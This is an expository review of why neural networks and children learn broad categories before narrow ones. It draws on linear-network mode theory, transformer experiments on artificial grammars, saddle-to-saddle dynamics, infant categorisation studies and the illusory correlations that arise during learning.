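Rumelhart's items come with a list of properties, whereas ordinary text has only words and their contexts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, applied the theory to text by building a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. A cell contains 1 if the word ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtracted each column's average and split the table into modes.

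Words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows, so the strong modes tend to pick out groups of related words. In a small data set of sentences like "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest mode separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. Zhao and Thrampoulidis showed that, with squared error and very small initial weights, a mode with singular value σ appears at a time proportional to 1/σ, as in a deep linear network.

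They get this result by assuming that the model can give each context any internal representation. This turns the problem into a two-layer linear network, but it also leaves the transformer out of the mathematics. The theory describes the order of learning that next-token prediction favours when the architecture does not constrain those representations. Zhao and Thrampoulidis leave open what role the transformer plays.

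Their experiment with a real two-layer transformer suggests that the architecture does not change the order much, at least on these data. By epoch 20, the transformer distinguished contexts that call for an animal from those that call for a plant. It learned finer classes, such as things that live in water and things that reproduce with pollen, between epochs 40 and 200. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, for which nobody has yet proved the 1/σ rule.

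On more natural text, single modes are often hard to interpret. Zhao and Thrampoulidis took 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and found that recognisable categories usually corresponded to a combination of modes. The first two modes together identified verbs, the third separated past tense from present tense, and the fifth distinguished "-ing" forms from other present-tense verbs. A category like "past-tense verb" therefore has no singular value of its own. Presumably a model can use the category only once it has learned the weakest of the modes involved, so it is harder to predict when the model will learn it than when it will learn *animal* in a toy data set.

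### A grammar with three levels

Linguists have proposed two opposite routes for learning grammar. A learner might start with very broad classes of words and then discover restrictions within them, or start with narrow patterns, such as how the verb "kick" is used, and later merge them into broader ones. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, built an artificial language to test which route a transformer takes.

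Every sentence has a word from category M, then one from N, one from P and one from Q, with 40 words in each category. N, P and Q are each divided into halves, and the three words must come from matching halves. P and Q are also divided into quarters of ten words, and the P and Q words must come from matching quarters. The broadest rule is that a Q word follows a P word. The middle rule determines which half of Q that word comes from, and the narrowest determines which quarter. A filler word at the start or end of each sentence keeps the models from relying on fixed positions. The grammar allows 320,000 sentences, not counting the fillers, and the models trained on 95% of the data.

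Wang and colleagues plotted one model's embeddings of all the P and Q words at 150 checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart. At step 24,000, P words and Q words formed separate clusters with no visible structure inside them. The halves had separated by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. These timings depend on judging clusters by eye in a two-dimensional plot of four-dimensional embeddings.

Wang and colleagues then trained 100 more models from different random starting weights. They gave each model the start of an unseen sentence and calculated the total probability it assigned to the words in Q, to those in the correct half of Q, and to those in the correct quarter. Averaged over the models, the total for Q rose first, followed by the half and then the quarter. The same thing happened in six versions of the language with different word orders, with ten models for each.

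The measure partly determines the order of these curves. Every word in the correct quarter is also in the correct half, and every word in the half is in Q, so the total for a broad category can never be lower than the total for a narrow one inside it. The broad category must therefore reach any fixed threshold first or at the same time. The gaps between the curves are more informative than their order. The table shows the expected totals, in per cent, for models with different amounts of knowledge.

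| What the model has learned | All of Q | Correct half | Correct quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 12 | 6 |
| A Q word comes next | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Which half of Q | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Which quarter of Q | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model that learned the narrowest rule first would go straight from the first row to the last, and its three curves would peak at the same time. The test can therefore distinguish broad-first learning from learning everything at once, but it cannot detect whether a model learned a narrow category before a broad one.

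A closer look at one model gives better evidence. After 15,000 steps, the 40 words it ranked as most likely were exactly the 40 words of Q. But the four quarters were mixed together in that ranking, and some words that never follow that beginning ranked above words that do. The model had learned the broad rule but was breaking the narrow one.

Wang and colleagues conclude that transformers generalise from the most abstract patterns first. The linear theory suggests the simpler explanation that the broad rule has more cues. Of the three earlier words, the M word shows only that a Q word will come, the N word also shows which half it will come from, and the P word shows both the half and the quarter. Three words therefore support the broad distinction, two the middle one and one the narrow one. If the model simply adds up their evidence, the relative strengths of the distinctions are √3, √2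 and 1. If it used only the P word, all three distinctions would be equally strong, and the theory would predict no order.

In a nested grammar, any word that signals a narrow category also signals the broader ones around it, so a broad category always has at least as many cues. An experiment on this language therefore cannot show whether models learn broad categories first because they are abstract or because they are better supported by cues. The models were also tiny, with one layer, one head and four-dimensional embeddings. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model with too few dimensions for all the modes keeps the strongest ones, and too few dimensions might also have delayed the narrow distinctions here.

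### Why learning pauses and then speeds up

The stages in these experiments look like those in deep linear networks, although the networks differ. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) offers an explanation that covers both. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

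The error is like the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for each weight. A saddle is a level point from which the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. Gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, so it slows down near a saddle.

The two-layer linear network starts close to one. For a single mode of strength s, with layer strengths c and d, the error is ½(s − cd)². Let u = (c + d)/√2 measure how far the layers have grown together, and v = (c − d)/√2 how far they have grown apart. Near zero, the error is approximately

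½s² − ½su² + ½sv²

The loss falls in the u direction and rises in the v direction, so zero is a saddle. Each S-shaped curve stays flat at the start while the network is near this saddle. Stronger modes leave it sooner because the loss falls more steeply along them.

After this escape, the network usually comes to another saddle. Zhang and colleagues explain why by comparing wide networks with narrow ones. A network with ten hidden units can act like a network with one, for instance if nine of the units are silent or if all ten are copies of each other. Copies receive the same corrections, so they stay copies. The wide network can then settle on the best solution available to a single unit, where the slope of the loss is zero. A one-unit network could not improve from there, but the wide network can still lower its loss by using its spare units. Its loss barely changes for a while, then the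 network adds roughly one more unit's worth of complexity and moves towards the next saddle.

What counts as a unit depends on the architecture. In a linear network, each escape adds one mode (or several, if they are equally strong). In a network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and pass positive ones on unchanged, each escape adds a bend to a function made of straight pieces. In a network built on attention, each escape adds a head. "Simple" here means that a few units are enough, which is different from "broad". The two coincide in a linear network trained on tree-shaped data, because the broad splits are the strongest modes. The general theory doesn't imply that the first attention head will learn *animal* and the second *bird*.

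Why one unit gets ahead of the others also varies. In linear networks, it depends on the data, since each mode grows at a rate set by its singular value. In a simplified form of attention without softmax, the starting weights matter more, because larger weights grow proportionally faster. Under the simplest equation of this type, dv/dt = v², a head that starts at 0.008 has reached only 0.04 when one that starts at 0.010 reaches 1. Under exponential growth, it would have reached 0.8.

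Zhang and colleagues tested this difference by making all the modes in the data equally strong. The linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention network kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding heads also shortened the attention network's plateaus, whereas adding units made little difference to the linear network. Knowing the training data may therefore not be enough to predict when each stage of a transformer's learning begins, because the timing can also depend partly on the random starting weights.

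The account does not cover every network. Large random starting weights remove the stages, as they do in deep linear networks. With intermediate starting weights, the network still goes roughly from simple to complex, but without obvious pauses. Networks with tanh units, whose output flattens out at both ends, probably do not generally move from saddle to saddle. Zhang and colleagues could analyse the movement between saddles only in two-layer networks, though their simulations show similar stages in many deeper ones. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* proves a partial result for greater depth, covering only the escape from the first saddle. On the best route away from that saddle, the strongest mode in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times as strong as any other, so at layer 16 it is at least twice as strong.

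The choice of optimiser also matters for transformers. Dragutinović and colleagues found that, in simplified attention, heads develop one at a time under gradient descent but all together under simplified Muon. They also trained small two-layer transformers with softmax to continue sequences that step around a circle of eight numbers. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used a step of −2. The transformer trained with gradient descent handled the new step almost as well as the practised step of 2, but the one trained with Muon did badly. The theory works best for plain gradient descent, which developers of large models do not use because it is currently too unstable for training them.

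### What the toy settings leave out

Jones and McClelland identify attention as the largest gap in their work. In "The robin in the tree has wings", the network has to connect "wings" with "robin" rather than "tree", which is closer to the verb. Attention spread evenly across the words would blend the two nouns and might make "leaves" as likely as "wings". To give "robin" more weight, the network has to learn suitable queries and keys, but these hardly changed in the 92-sentence experiment. In real text, how early a model can use a fact about robins may depend on when it learns to find the subject of a sentence, as well as on how strong the fact is in the data.

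Natural data also do not fit neatly into a tree. In the 92 sentences, the modes did not line up perfectly with Quillian's hierarchy, and Jones and McClelland expect the same of larger natural data sets. In English text, "robins" can be grouped with birds by meaning, with "tables" as a plural noun, and with every other word that ends in "s" by spelling. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared checkpoints from two families of openly released models, Pythia and OLMo. The early checkpoints mostly detected surface patterns such as suffixes and irregular plurals, and detectors for more abstract grammar became important later. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' argument that language models cannot begin with patterns as local as the assembly of words from pieces. It fits the linear theory better, because a common suffix appears on many words and could easily form a strong mode.

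The artificial grammar also leaves out rare words, since all the words in a category are equally common. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show the effect of unequal frequency in a small image network trained on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. The singular values are about 3.2 for the distinction between the two common digits, 2.3 for common versus rare, and 1 for the distinction between the two rare digits. The network learned the common digits first and confused the rare ones until near the end of training. All four categories were equally broad, so frequency alone produced this order.

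Frequency has a similar effect in full-sized language models. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the embeddings of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B over 339 checkpoints. Within about 10,000 steps, similarities between embeddings agreed with human judgements of word similarity nearly as well as they did at the end of training. The embeddings of frequent words and of function words like "the" and "of" settled early, whereas those of rare words still carried traces of their random starting values when training ended. One reason is that gradient descent can't correct a word's input embedding from a batch of text that doesn't contain the word. A model might therefore learn a narrow distinction between two common birds well before it learns which broad category an obscure animal belongs to.

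Large models also seem to learn base rates before context. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Read Out* that language models first predict from the overall frequency of words, then from pairs of neighbouring words, and only later from richer context. They also found that the output matrix can lag behind the rest of the network early in training, which makes it harder to date when a model learns something. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe of the internal activity could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance. In small models, raising the learning rate of only the output matrix closed a similar gap sooner. Two models could therefore learn a distinction internally at the same time but show it in their answers at different times.

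He and colleagues also tested when word categories appear, using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. They took 35 of its broadest categories, such as nouns for animals, and trained probes to recognise the members of each from the output matrix of Pythia-160M. All 35 became detectable within the first 1,000 steps, and 33 of them made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Broad categories evidently form very early in real pretraining, and at nearly the same time. The test included no narrower categories, so it is still unknown whether the broad ones form first. Answering that would require probing nested categories, such as *animal*, *bird* and *songbird*, on the same closely spaced checkpoints, with words of similar frequency at every level.

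## Whether children learn broad categories first

The networks described so far mostly learn broad distinctions first when their data form a tree. Psychologists have found evidence of two different orders in children. Infants who handle toys often separate animals from vehicles but treat dogs and rabbits alike. Older children, however, name and sort things at the middle, or basic, level before they can reliably sort by broad categories such as *animal*. Psychologists call broad categories superordinate and narrow ones, such as *robin*, subordinate. Researchers who study infants often call a broad category "global" if the child has not yet divided it.

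### Broad distinctions in judgement and play

Findings that Frank Keil published in 1979 reminded McClelland of Rumelhart's network. Keil studied ontological distinctions, which concern the kinds of thing that exist and the properties each kind could have. For example, "The rabbit is an hour long" is odd rather than just false, because a rabbit isn't the kind of thing that has a duration. A child who finds the sentence silly must already distinguish objects from events. Younger children drew only the broadest of these distinctions, and older ones made finer divisions within them. Saxe and colleagues treat this order as one of the regularities that a theory of learning should explain. But Keil's results cannot show whether an infant learns *animal* before *dog*, because his method only works with children who understand sentences, and the split between objects and events is far broader than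 the one between animals and plants.

To study categories in younger children, Mandler, Bauer and McDonough (1991), in *Separating the Sheep from the Goats*, recorded how toddlers played with mixed sets of toys. By 18 months, the toddlers grouped animals and vehicles but did not clearly separate the basic categories within either group. Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, sums up these and similar experiments, in which children aged 1½ and 2 also grouped plants, furniture and eating utensils. Even at 2, they showed no sign of separating dogs from rabbits, cars from motorcycles, trees from cacti, tables from chairs or spoons from forks, though they did separate dogs from birds and fish, and cars from aeroplanes. As in looking tests, the failures are weak evidence that children don't know these differences, since a child may know a difference and not act on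 it.

Mandler and McDonough used a handling test with infants of 7 to 11 months. It works like the looking test for categories, except that the infant holds realistic models, one at a time. The researchers count only active examination, not mouthing, banging or passive looking. In their 1993 study, the infants separated animals from vehicles. From 9 months they also separated birds from aeroplanes, although all the models had outstretched wings and very similar shapes. They did not separate dogs from rabbits or from fish.

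In later experiments with the same test, infants separated furniture from animals and vehicles by 9 months. They also separated plants from animals and vehicles at 11 months, the only age at which the researchers tested plants. No age group separated tables, chairs and beds from one another. Infants failed to separate dogs from cats at 7 months, began to succeed at 9 and clearly succeeded at 11.

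There are exceptions to this broad-first order. Infants of the same age who failed to distinguish kinds of animals did distinguish kinds of vehicles. Mandler suggests that babies in southern California spend so much time in cars that they learn about different vehicles early, but nobody had tested this when she wrote. The amount of practice during a test also seems to matter. Waxman and Markow gave 12-month-olds half as many practice trials, and the infants separated cows from dinosaurs but not animals from vehicles. With so few examples, infants may be able to learn what cows have in common but not what very different animals have in common.

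### The middle level in sorting and naming

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, argued that basic categories come first because they follow the natural clusters of properties in the world. Two chairs share many attributes, look alike and call for the same movements. Members of a broader category such as furniture, for example a chair and a bed, have much less in common. Kitchen chairs, a narrower category, share most of their attributes with other chairs. In one experiment, adults heard a name and then confirmed that it matched a picture. They took 535 milliseconds with basic names such as *chair*, 591 with superordinate names and 659 with subordinate names.

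Rosch and colleagues showed children three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing. In the basic sets, the matching pair belonged to the same basic category, such as two cats shown with a car. In the superordinate sets, the pair shared only a superordinate category, such as a cat and a dog shown with a car. Three-year-olds chose correctly on 99% of the basic sets but only 55% of the superordinate ones. Guessing would give 33%, so a child who knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score 55%. Four-year-olds, who were 14 months older on average, scored 100% on the basic sets and 96% on the superordinate ones.

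Somewhat older children, aged five and six, showed a similar gap when they had to sort 16 pictures into four groups. Of 16 children, 14 succeeded when the groups were basic categories, and 8 of 16 succeeded when the groups were superordinate ones.

Mandler objects that these tests did not isolate the basic level. A child who knows only that cats are animals can tell that two cats belong together and a car does not. A fair test would ask the child to separate cats from dogs. The objection is good, but it doesn't explain the poor scores on the superordinate sets, since a child who relied on the difference between animals and vehicles would have solved those as well. Mandler attributes those scores to the sorting task. Five-year-olds list many of the same items when asked for examples of clothing or furniture, so they probably know the categories by which they failed to sort. Rosch's results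 show that children find it easier to match things that are more alike, but they don't establish that children learned *cat* before *animal*.

Rosch and colleagues did not test subordinate sorting, because even the youngest children sorted almost perfectly at the basic level. In 1982, Mervis and Crisafi compared all three levels and again found an advantage for the basic level, but Mandler lists their study among those with the same flaw.

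The basic-level advantage is even clearer in children's speech. Thirty three-year-olds named pictures, and all but one of the 270 names they gave were basic-level words. When the children made mistakes, they used the wrong basic-level word, such as "blueberries" for grapes. Rosch and colleagues also went through weekly two-hour recordings of a girl called Sarah, made when she was starting to learn language. Almost all the words she used for things in nine common categories were basic-level words.

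But children learn their words from adults, who strongly prefer basic names. When Rosch and colleagues asked students to name pictures, about 99% of the answers were basic, even when the pictures were so different that "furniture" or "clothing" would have been enough to tell them apart. General word frequency doesn't explain this preference. In 9 of the 15 comparisons the researchers could make, the superordinate word was more frequent, yet the students almost never used it. The relevant frequency for a child, though, is how often people say "chair" or "furniture" when she is looking at a chair. Rosch and colleagues remark that if parents mainly use basic terms, this supports their argument. It may well show that basic names are useful, but it also means that a child could say "chair" first even if she had grasped *furniture* earlier.

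A language's vocabulary limits the evidence in the same way, because a child cannot learn a word that her language lacks, even if she understands the category. Rosch's team asked four users of American Sign Language about signs for six groups of things, such as tools and fruit. They had consistent signs for 90% of the basic categories, 33% of the superordinate ones and 8% of the subordinate ones.

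Sorting depends less on vocabulary than naming does, so a child's first words are a poor guide to her first categories. The three-year-olds who sorted 99% of the basic sets correctly could name only 65% of the pairs. Children aged about 4 to 10 named pairs of animals correctly far more often than pairs of vehicles, but sorted both equally well.

The basic level also varies with the learner's knowledge. Anthropologists had reported that people in other societies treat kinds such as *oak* as basic, but Rosch's city-dwelling students treated *tree*, *fish* and *bird* as basic. One student, a former aeroplane mechanic, knew many more attributes of aeroplanes than the others and so made finer distinctions between types of aeroplane. By Rosch's measure, *dog* and *bird* are both basic categories. Mandler's toddlers distinguished dogs from birds in the same age range in which they separated animals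 from vehicles, but they did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, which are also basic categories and look more alike. Part of the disagreement over which level comes first is therefore about which contrast should represent the basic level.

### Infants who look at pictures

Researchers can use looking tests to compare the levels long before children speak. Quinn, Eimas and Rosenkrantz (1993), in *Evidence for representations of perceptually similar natural categories*, tested infants aged 3 and 4 months. Each infant saw 12 photographs of cats or 12 of dogs, in pairs, for 90 seconds in total, and then a new animal of the same kind next to a bird. Infants spent 62% of their looking time on the bird after seeing dogs and 64% after seeing cats, where 50% would mean no preference.

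Cats and dogs were harder to separate. After seeing cats, infants treated a dog as new, but after seeing dogs, they did not treat a cat as new. This asymmetry disappeared when the researchers replaced the dog pictures with a less varied set.

Mareschal, French and Quinn (2000), in *A Connectionist Account of Asymmetric Category Learning in Early Infancy*, explain the asymmetry with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its error on a new picture represents the infant's looking time. As an invented example, suppose noses are 2 to 3 centimetres wide in the cat pictures and 1 to 5 in the dog pictures. A learner who has seen only cats will find many of the dogs unusual, but one who has seen only dogs has already seen noses across the cats' whole range of widths. Such a network also predicted that when infants learn one category after the other, how much the second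 disrupts memory of the first would depend on the order. A later experiment with infants of the same age found the predicted pattern.

Mermillod and colleagues (2013) argue that the original model describes older infants better than 3- and 4-month-olds. They also cite an earlier criticism that such models explained how infants of this age form categories without accounting for developmental change. The models are therefore limited as evidence about learning order. The looking experiments are too, because they show which categories an infant can form within a minute or two, which she may not have had beforehand.

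Picture tests of broad categories give mixed results. Behl-Chadha found that infants of 3 and 4 months could form a category of mammals. *The Emergence of Perceptual Category Representations During Early Development* (Quinn and Johnson, 1996) reports that this category excluded birds, fish and furniture. Mandler accepts the result for birds but considers it inconclusive for fish and furniture, because the infants' preferences for particular pictures may have affected it. She adds that the infants needed more practice than in the basic-level experiments, and that they did not separate furniture from vehicles.

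Quinn and Johnson later found a clearer order in younger infants. In 1998 they reported that 2-month-olds distinguished mammals from furniture but not cats from other mammals. The table lists these results beside those from handling and touching studies.

| Age | Test | Broad distinctions | Finer distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Looking at pictures | Mammals and furniture: yes | Cats and other mammals: no |
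| 3–4 months | Looking at pictures | Mammals and birds: yes; furniture and vehicles: no | Cats and dogs: depends on the pictures; horses and zebras: yes |
| 7 months | Handling models | Animals and vehicles: yes | Cats and dogs: no |
| 9 months | Handling models | Animals and furniture: yes | Cats and dogs: partly |
| 11 months | Handling models | Animals and plants: yes | Cats and dogs: yes; tables and chairs: no |
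| 18–24 months | Touching toys in succession | Animals and vehicles: yes | Dogs and birds: yes; dogs and rabbits: no |

The change between 2 months and 3 or 4 months is probably the best evidence in the table for a broad-first order, because both ages were tested with the same method. But the younger infants may have failed to separate cats from other mammals because they see less detail. Comparisons further down the table are less reliable. Infants seem to distinguish cats from dogs at 3 months, lose the distinction by 7 months and regain it by 11, but the 3-month result came from a different test than the later ones.

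Brain recordings do not require infants to show a preference. In *Neural Markers of Categorization in 6-Month-Old Infants*, Quinn, Westerlund and Nelson (2006) recorded infants' brain activity as they looked at cats and then at new cats mixed with dogs. They found distinct electrical signals for learning the familiar category and for responding to the new one. The experiment covered one age and one contrast, so it cannot show whether infants learn *animal* or *cat* first. To find out, researchers would need to record the same infants over several months, using pictures that allow comparisons at both levels. They would then have to check whether the infants use the difference that appears in their brain activity, just as with probes of a network.

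### Recognising an animal and knowing what it is

Mandler explains the conflict between pictures and toys by proposing that infants have two kinds of category. Perceptual categories are based on how things look. They form automatically, without attention, and let an infant recognise a cat before she knows what a cat is. Conceptual categories are based on what things do and what happens to them. If an infant's first idea of an animal is something that starts to move by itself and reacts to other things, that idea will fit nearly all animals, so her first concepts will be broad.

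Her main evidence is how infants generalise. In experiments like those in Mandler and McDonough (1996), an adult uses small models to act out an event, such as an animal drinking, and the infant then imitates it with other models. Infants extended the event across a whole domain, such as animals. The deep linear network similarly extends a new fact to all the animals when it can distinguish only animals from plants.

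Other psychologists think appearance alone could explain the broad categories. Rakison and Butterworth proposed in 1998 that infants may rely on visible parts, such as legs and wheels. An infant could then separate animals from vehicles without understanding what either can do. Others have suggested that infants may use texture, or the curved outlines of animals and the straighter ones of vehicles. *Infants' Rapid Learning About Self-Propelled Objects* notes that researchers have not agreed on which features define these categories for infants.

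None of these cues is enough by itself. Legs do not explain why 9-month-olds separate animals from furniture, since chairs and tables have legs too. Overall shape does not explain how they separate birds from aeroplanes. Curved outlines might, but Mandler asks why infants would then expect curved things to drink but not straight-sided ones. She also objects that the perceptual account has to pick a different cue for each experiment.

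A network can combine several cues, such as legs, texture, outline and movement, giving the most weight to those that vary together. Movement would then be one more property in the training data, and very useful for separating animals from furniture. Mandler objects that infants interpret movement as well as seeing it, and points out that 5-month-olds attend more to the goal of a reach than to its path. She may be right, but one could add "has goals" to the list of properties without changing how the theory derives the learning order. A broad-first order is therefore compatible with either side of this dispute.

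The puzzling results with cats and dogs also have more than one possible explanation. Mandler thinks that a crude early concept of *animal* may temporarily override a finer perceptual skill. Alternatively, the model animals may have shown too little facial detail. Quinn and Johnson describe experiments in which infants separated cats from dogs when they could see only the heads, but not when they could see only the bodies. Mandler says that photographs show finer detail than the models do. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving infants of the same age photographs and models with equal facial detail.

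### Testing the theory on children

Quinn and Johnson tested the theory using 13 features, such as ear length and number of legs, measured from photographs in the infant experiments. The pictures showed cats, dogs, elephants, rabbits, chairs, tables, beds and dressers. They trained a small nonlinear network to give each picture both a basic name and a broad one, *mammal* or *furniture*. The network learned the broad distinction after 120 presentations, or about five per picture. It learned its first basic category, elephants, by 960 presentations and its last, chairs, by 7,200.

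Most of the features describe the head, which furniture lacks, so the features may have made the broad distinction unusually easy. Quinn and Johnson therefore repeated the simulation without the face and tail features, leaving only four. The network learned much more slowly and never learned to distinguish cats from dogs, but it still learned the broad distinction first.

In another version, they replaced *mammal* and *furniture* with two arbitrary groups. Cats, elephants, chairs and beds belonged to group A, and dogs, rabbits, tables and dressers to group B. These groups were as large as the original ones, and their labels appeared just as often. The network did not learn the new groups before the basic categories, although its hidden units still separated mammals from furniture early on. This supports Saxe and colleagues' claim that the order depends on the structure of the data, since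 breadth and label frequency alone did not put a category first.

Quinn and Johnson also trained the network without any broad names. After 480 presentations, when the network had not yet learned any basic names, the average activity of one hidden unit was between 0.08 and 0.21 for each kind of mammal and between 0.80 and 0.83 for each kind of furniture. A child who hears only basic names might also separate the broad groups first, even though all her words would be basic, as in Rosch's data.

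The network's broad-first order was published two years before Quinn and Johnson reported the same order in 2-month-olds, so the infant result is a modest success for this kind of model. Mandler cautions that learners will pick up the largest differences in any set of pictures first, whether the set is broad or narrow. Learning mammals before cats in one set therefore does not show whether the features separating mammals from birds are generally easier to learn than those separating cats from dogs.

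Rosch's account of the basic level might seem to imply the opposite order, but in a deep linear network it generally doesn't. Suppose there are eight items in two superordinate categories. Each superordinate category contains two basic categories, and each basic category contains two items. Members of a superordinate category share one property, members of a basic category share eight more, and each item has one property of its own. Items in different superordinate categories share nothing. Most of the shared properties therefore belong to the basic level, as Rosch proposed. The counting rule for the strength of a mode gives the following values, with half-learning times for modes that start at a strength of 0.001:

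| Distinction | Squared singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| Superordinate | 10 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 21 | 0.92τ |
| Basic | (10 + 9) − (1 + 1) = 17 | 1.01τ |
| Subordinate | 10 − 9 = 1 | 3.45τ |

The superordinate distinction still comes first, but only narrowly. The properties that chairs share also help to separate furniture from animals, so strengthening the basic categories strengthens the broad split too, and giving them even more properties would not reverse the order. The order would reverse only if basic categories in the same superordinate group were less alike than those in different groups, which is the condition Saxe and colleagues identified.

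With learning times this close, a small change in the test could decide which distinction appears first. That could explain why studies of infants disagree, but this explanation was chosen after seeing the results. The theory can fit almost any of the findings if researchers are free to choose the properties. For example, they could add facial detail to explain why 3-month-olds separate cats from dogs, movement to explain why older infants separate animals from vehicles, and hours spent in cars to explain why Californian infants divided vehicles early.

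To make a real prediction, researchers would need to work out the strengths before testing the child's categories. Head-mounted cameras could record how often an infant sees dogs, cars and chairs, what they do and which words people use for them. But the recordings would not show which features she notices. Those features also change as she grows, while the theory assumes that the training data stay the same. Pereira and Smith, for example, report that children pay increasing attention to shape in naming tasks between 18 and 30 months.

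A network may not notice the same features as a child. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught the same new categories to an image network and to children aged 5 to 7. In one condition, they labelled only one of six practice pairs and made the relevant feature easy to spot. The children then scored 100% on categories defined by shape and 69% on those defined by size, while the network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size. A network trained on complete recordings of a child's life might therefore learn categories in a different order from the child.

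Researchers would need to measure separately which features infants notice, for example by changing one feature at a time in a looking test. They could combine those measurements with the camera recordings to calculate the expected order, then test every level with the same method. Comparing children with different experiences would make the test more demanding. If the theory is right, infants who spend a lot of time in traffic and rarely see animals should distinguish kinds of vehicles relatively early, while infants on farms should distinguish kinds of animals sooner.

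## False beliefs that appear during learning

A learner that can separate animals from plants, but not one animal from another, will tend to give every animal the properties of the average animal. Some of those properties will be wrong. A child may say that worms have bones, for instance, although nobody has told her so and she has never looked inside one. Saxe and colleagues call such errors illusory correlations, meaning false beliefs about an item that arise during learning although no experience taught them. (In social psychology, the term refers instead to seeing a link between a group and a trait that the evidence doesn't support.)

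Any theory in which learners simply add one fact after another has trouble explaining false beliefs that appear during learning, because such learners should only get closer to the truth. *Précis of semantic cognition* (Rogers and McClelland, 2008) lists such beliefs among the main phenomena that a theory of concepts has to explain, and notes that adults hold them too.

### What children said about bones and legs

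The example of children saying that worms have bones comes from Susan Carey's book *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985), which examined what children understand about living things. Saxe and colleagues repeat it without ages or percentages, so their version shows that some children say this, but not how many do or when they start and stop.

The usual citation for legs is a 1998 handbook chapter by Gelman and Williams. *First Principles Organize Attention to and Learning About Relevant Data* (Gelman, 1990) had already described a closely related experiment by Gelman and Massey. They showed photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues, wheeled objects and other complicated objects to 20 children aged 3 and 4, and asked whether each thing could go up and down a hill by itself. Twelve children answered as if all animals could move themselves and everything else needed help. Another five followed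 the same rule with exceptions, for example when an animal seemed too small for the hill.

Many children justified their answers by mentioning legs or feet, sometimes ones the photograph didn't show. A child of 3 years and 7 months said that an echidna, a spiny mammal, had feet, but when the experimenter asked her to point to them, she said she couldn't see them. Another child said the echidna had little legs and then wondered whether they were underneath. The first child also insisted that a metal figurine had no feet, even when the experimenter pointed to its feet.

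But echidnas do have legs, so these children correctly inferred something the picture did not show. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of false beliefs than Jones and McClelland suggest when they cite the 1998 chapter for children who give legs even to animals that lack them. The child who denied that the figurine had feet is a better example of a belief that contradicts what a child can see. That is one child, though, and another in the same study said that a metal bird had "funny feet".

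Gelman and Meek also asked ten children at each of the ages 3, 4 and 5, without showing them pictures, what is inside various things. The five-year-olds said that people, elephants, cats, mice and birds all have blood and bones inside. The three-year-olds mostly mentioned food and bones, and one child described blood running through "pipe-bones". All five animals do have bones, so the answers were again true, but they suggest how the error about worms could arise, since "bones" was already the standard answer for every animal on the list.

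### How a network comes to predict that salmon fly

The deep linear network produces errors of this kind even when its training data contain every fact, true and false. In the earlier example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, only the canary flies. Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the shares of the common, animal–plant and canary–salmon modes that the network has learned so far, each running from 0 to 1. Its score for "the salmon flies" is then

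0.25f₁ + 0.25f₂ − 0.5f₃

The first two terms raise the salmon's value to 0.5, the average for the two animals, and the third removes this error. The strongest modes grow first, so the third term corrects the error late. If all three modes grew together, the terms would cancel throughout learning.

The table shows the result when every mode starts at a strength of 0.001. The last column is the sum of the squared errors over all 28 combinations of item and property.

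| Time | Salmon flies | Canary flies | Oak flies | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.0 |
| 1τ | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 10.9 |
| 2τ | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 3.0 |
| 2.6τ | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 3τ | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| 4τ | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.1 |
| 5τ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The salmon's score for flying peaks at about 0.38 near 2.6τ, when the canary's score is only 0.53. Smaller initial weights separate the stages more cleanly and make the error larger. If the modes start at a strength of one millionth, the peak is 0.48, and as the initial weights shrink further it approaches 0.5, the share of animals that fly. By the same reasoning, if nine in ten animals have a property, the tenth animal's score for it could reach almost 0.9. The errors should be worst for properties that nearly all members of a category share. Having bones is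 probably one such property among the animals a child knows.

The salmon's score for flying rises although the training data mark it as flightless in every epoch. Suppose the network has learned only the common mode and now learns the animal–plant mode. This raises the scores for four false properties: the salmon flying, the canary swimming, the oak having petals and the rose having bark. These increases add 0.75 to the squared error, but the same change removes 3.75 elsewhere, mainly by correcting the scores for moving and having roots. The network could avoid the four errors only by using its two finest modes, whose weights are still so small that they respond slowly.

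Saxe and colleagues show that a score can rise and fall in this way whenever different modes push it in opposite directions. This is common. In the four-item example, the scores for all 16 false combinations rise temporarily, including the score for "the oak moves", which reaches about 0.31.

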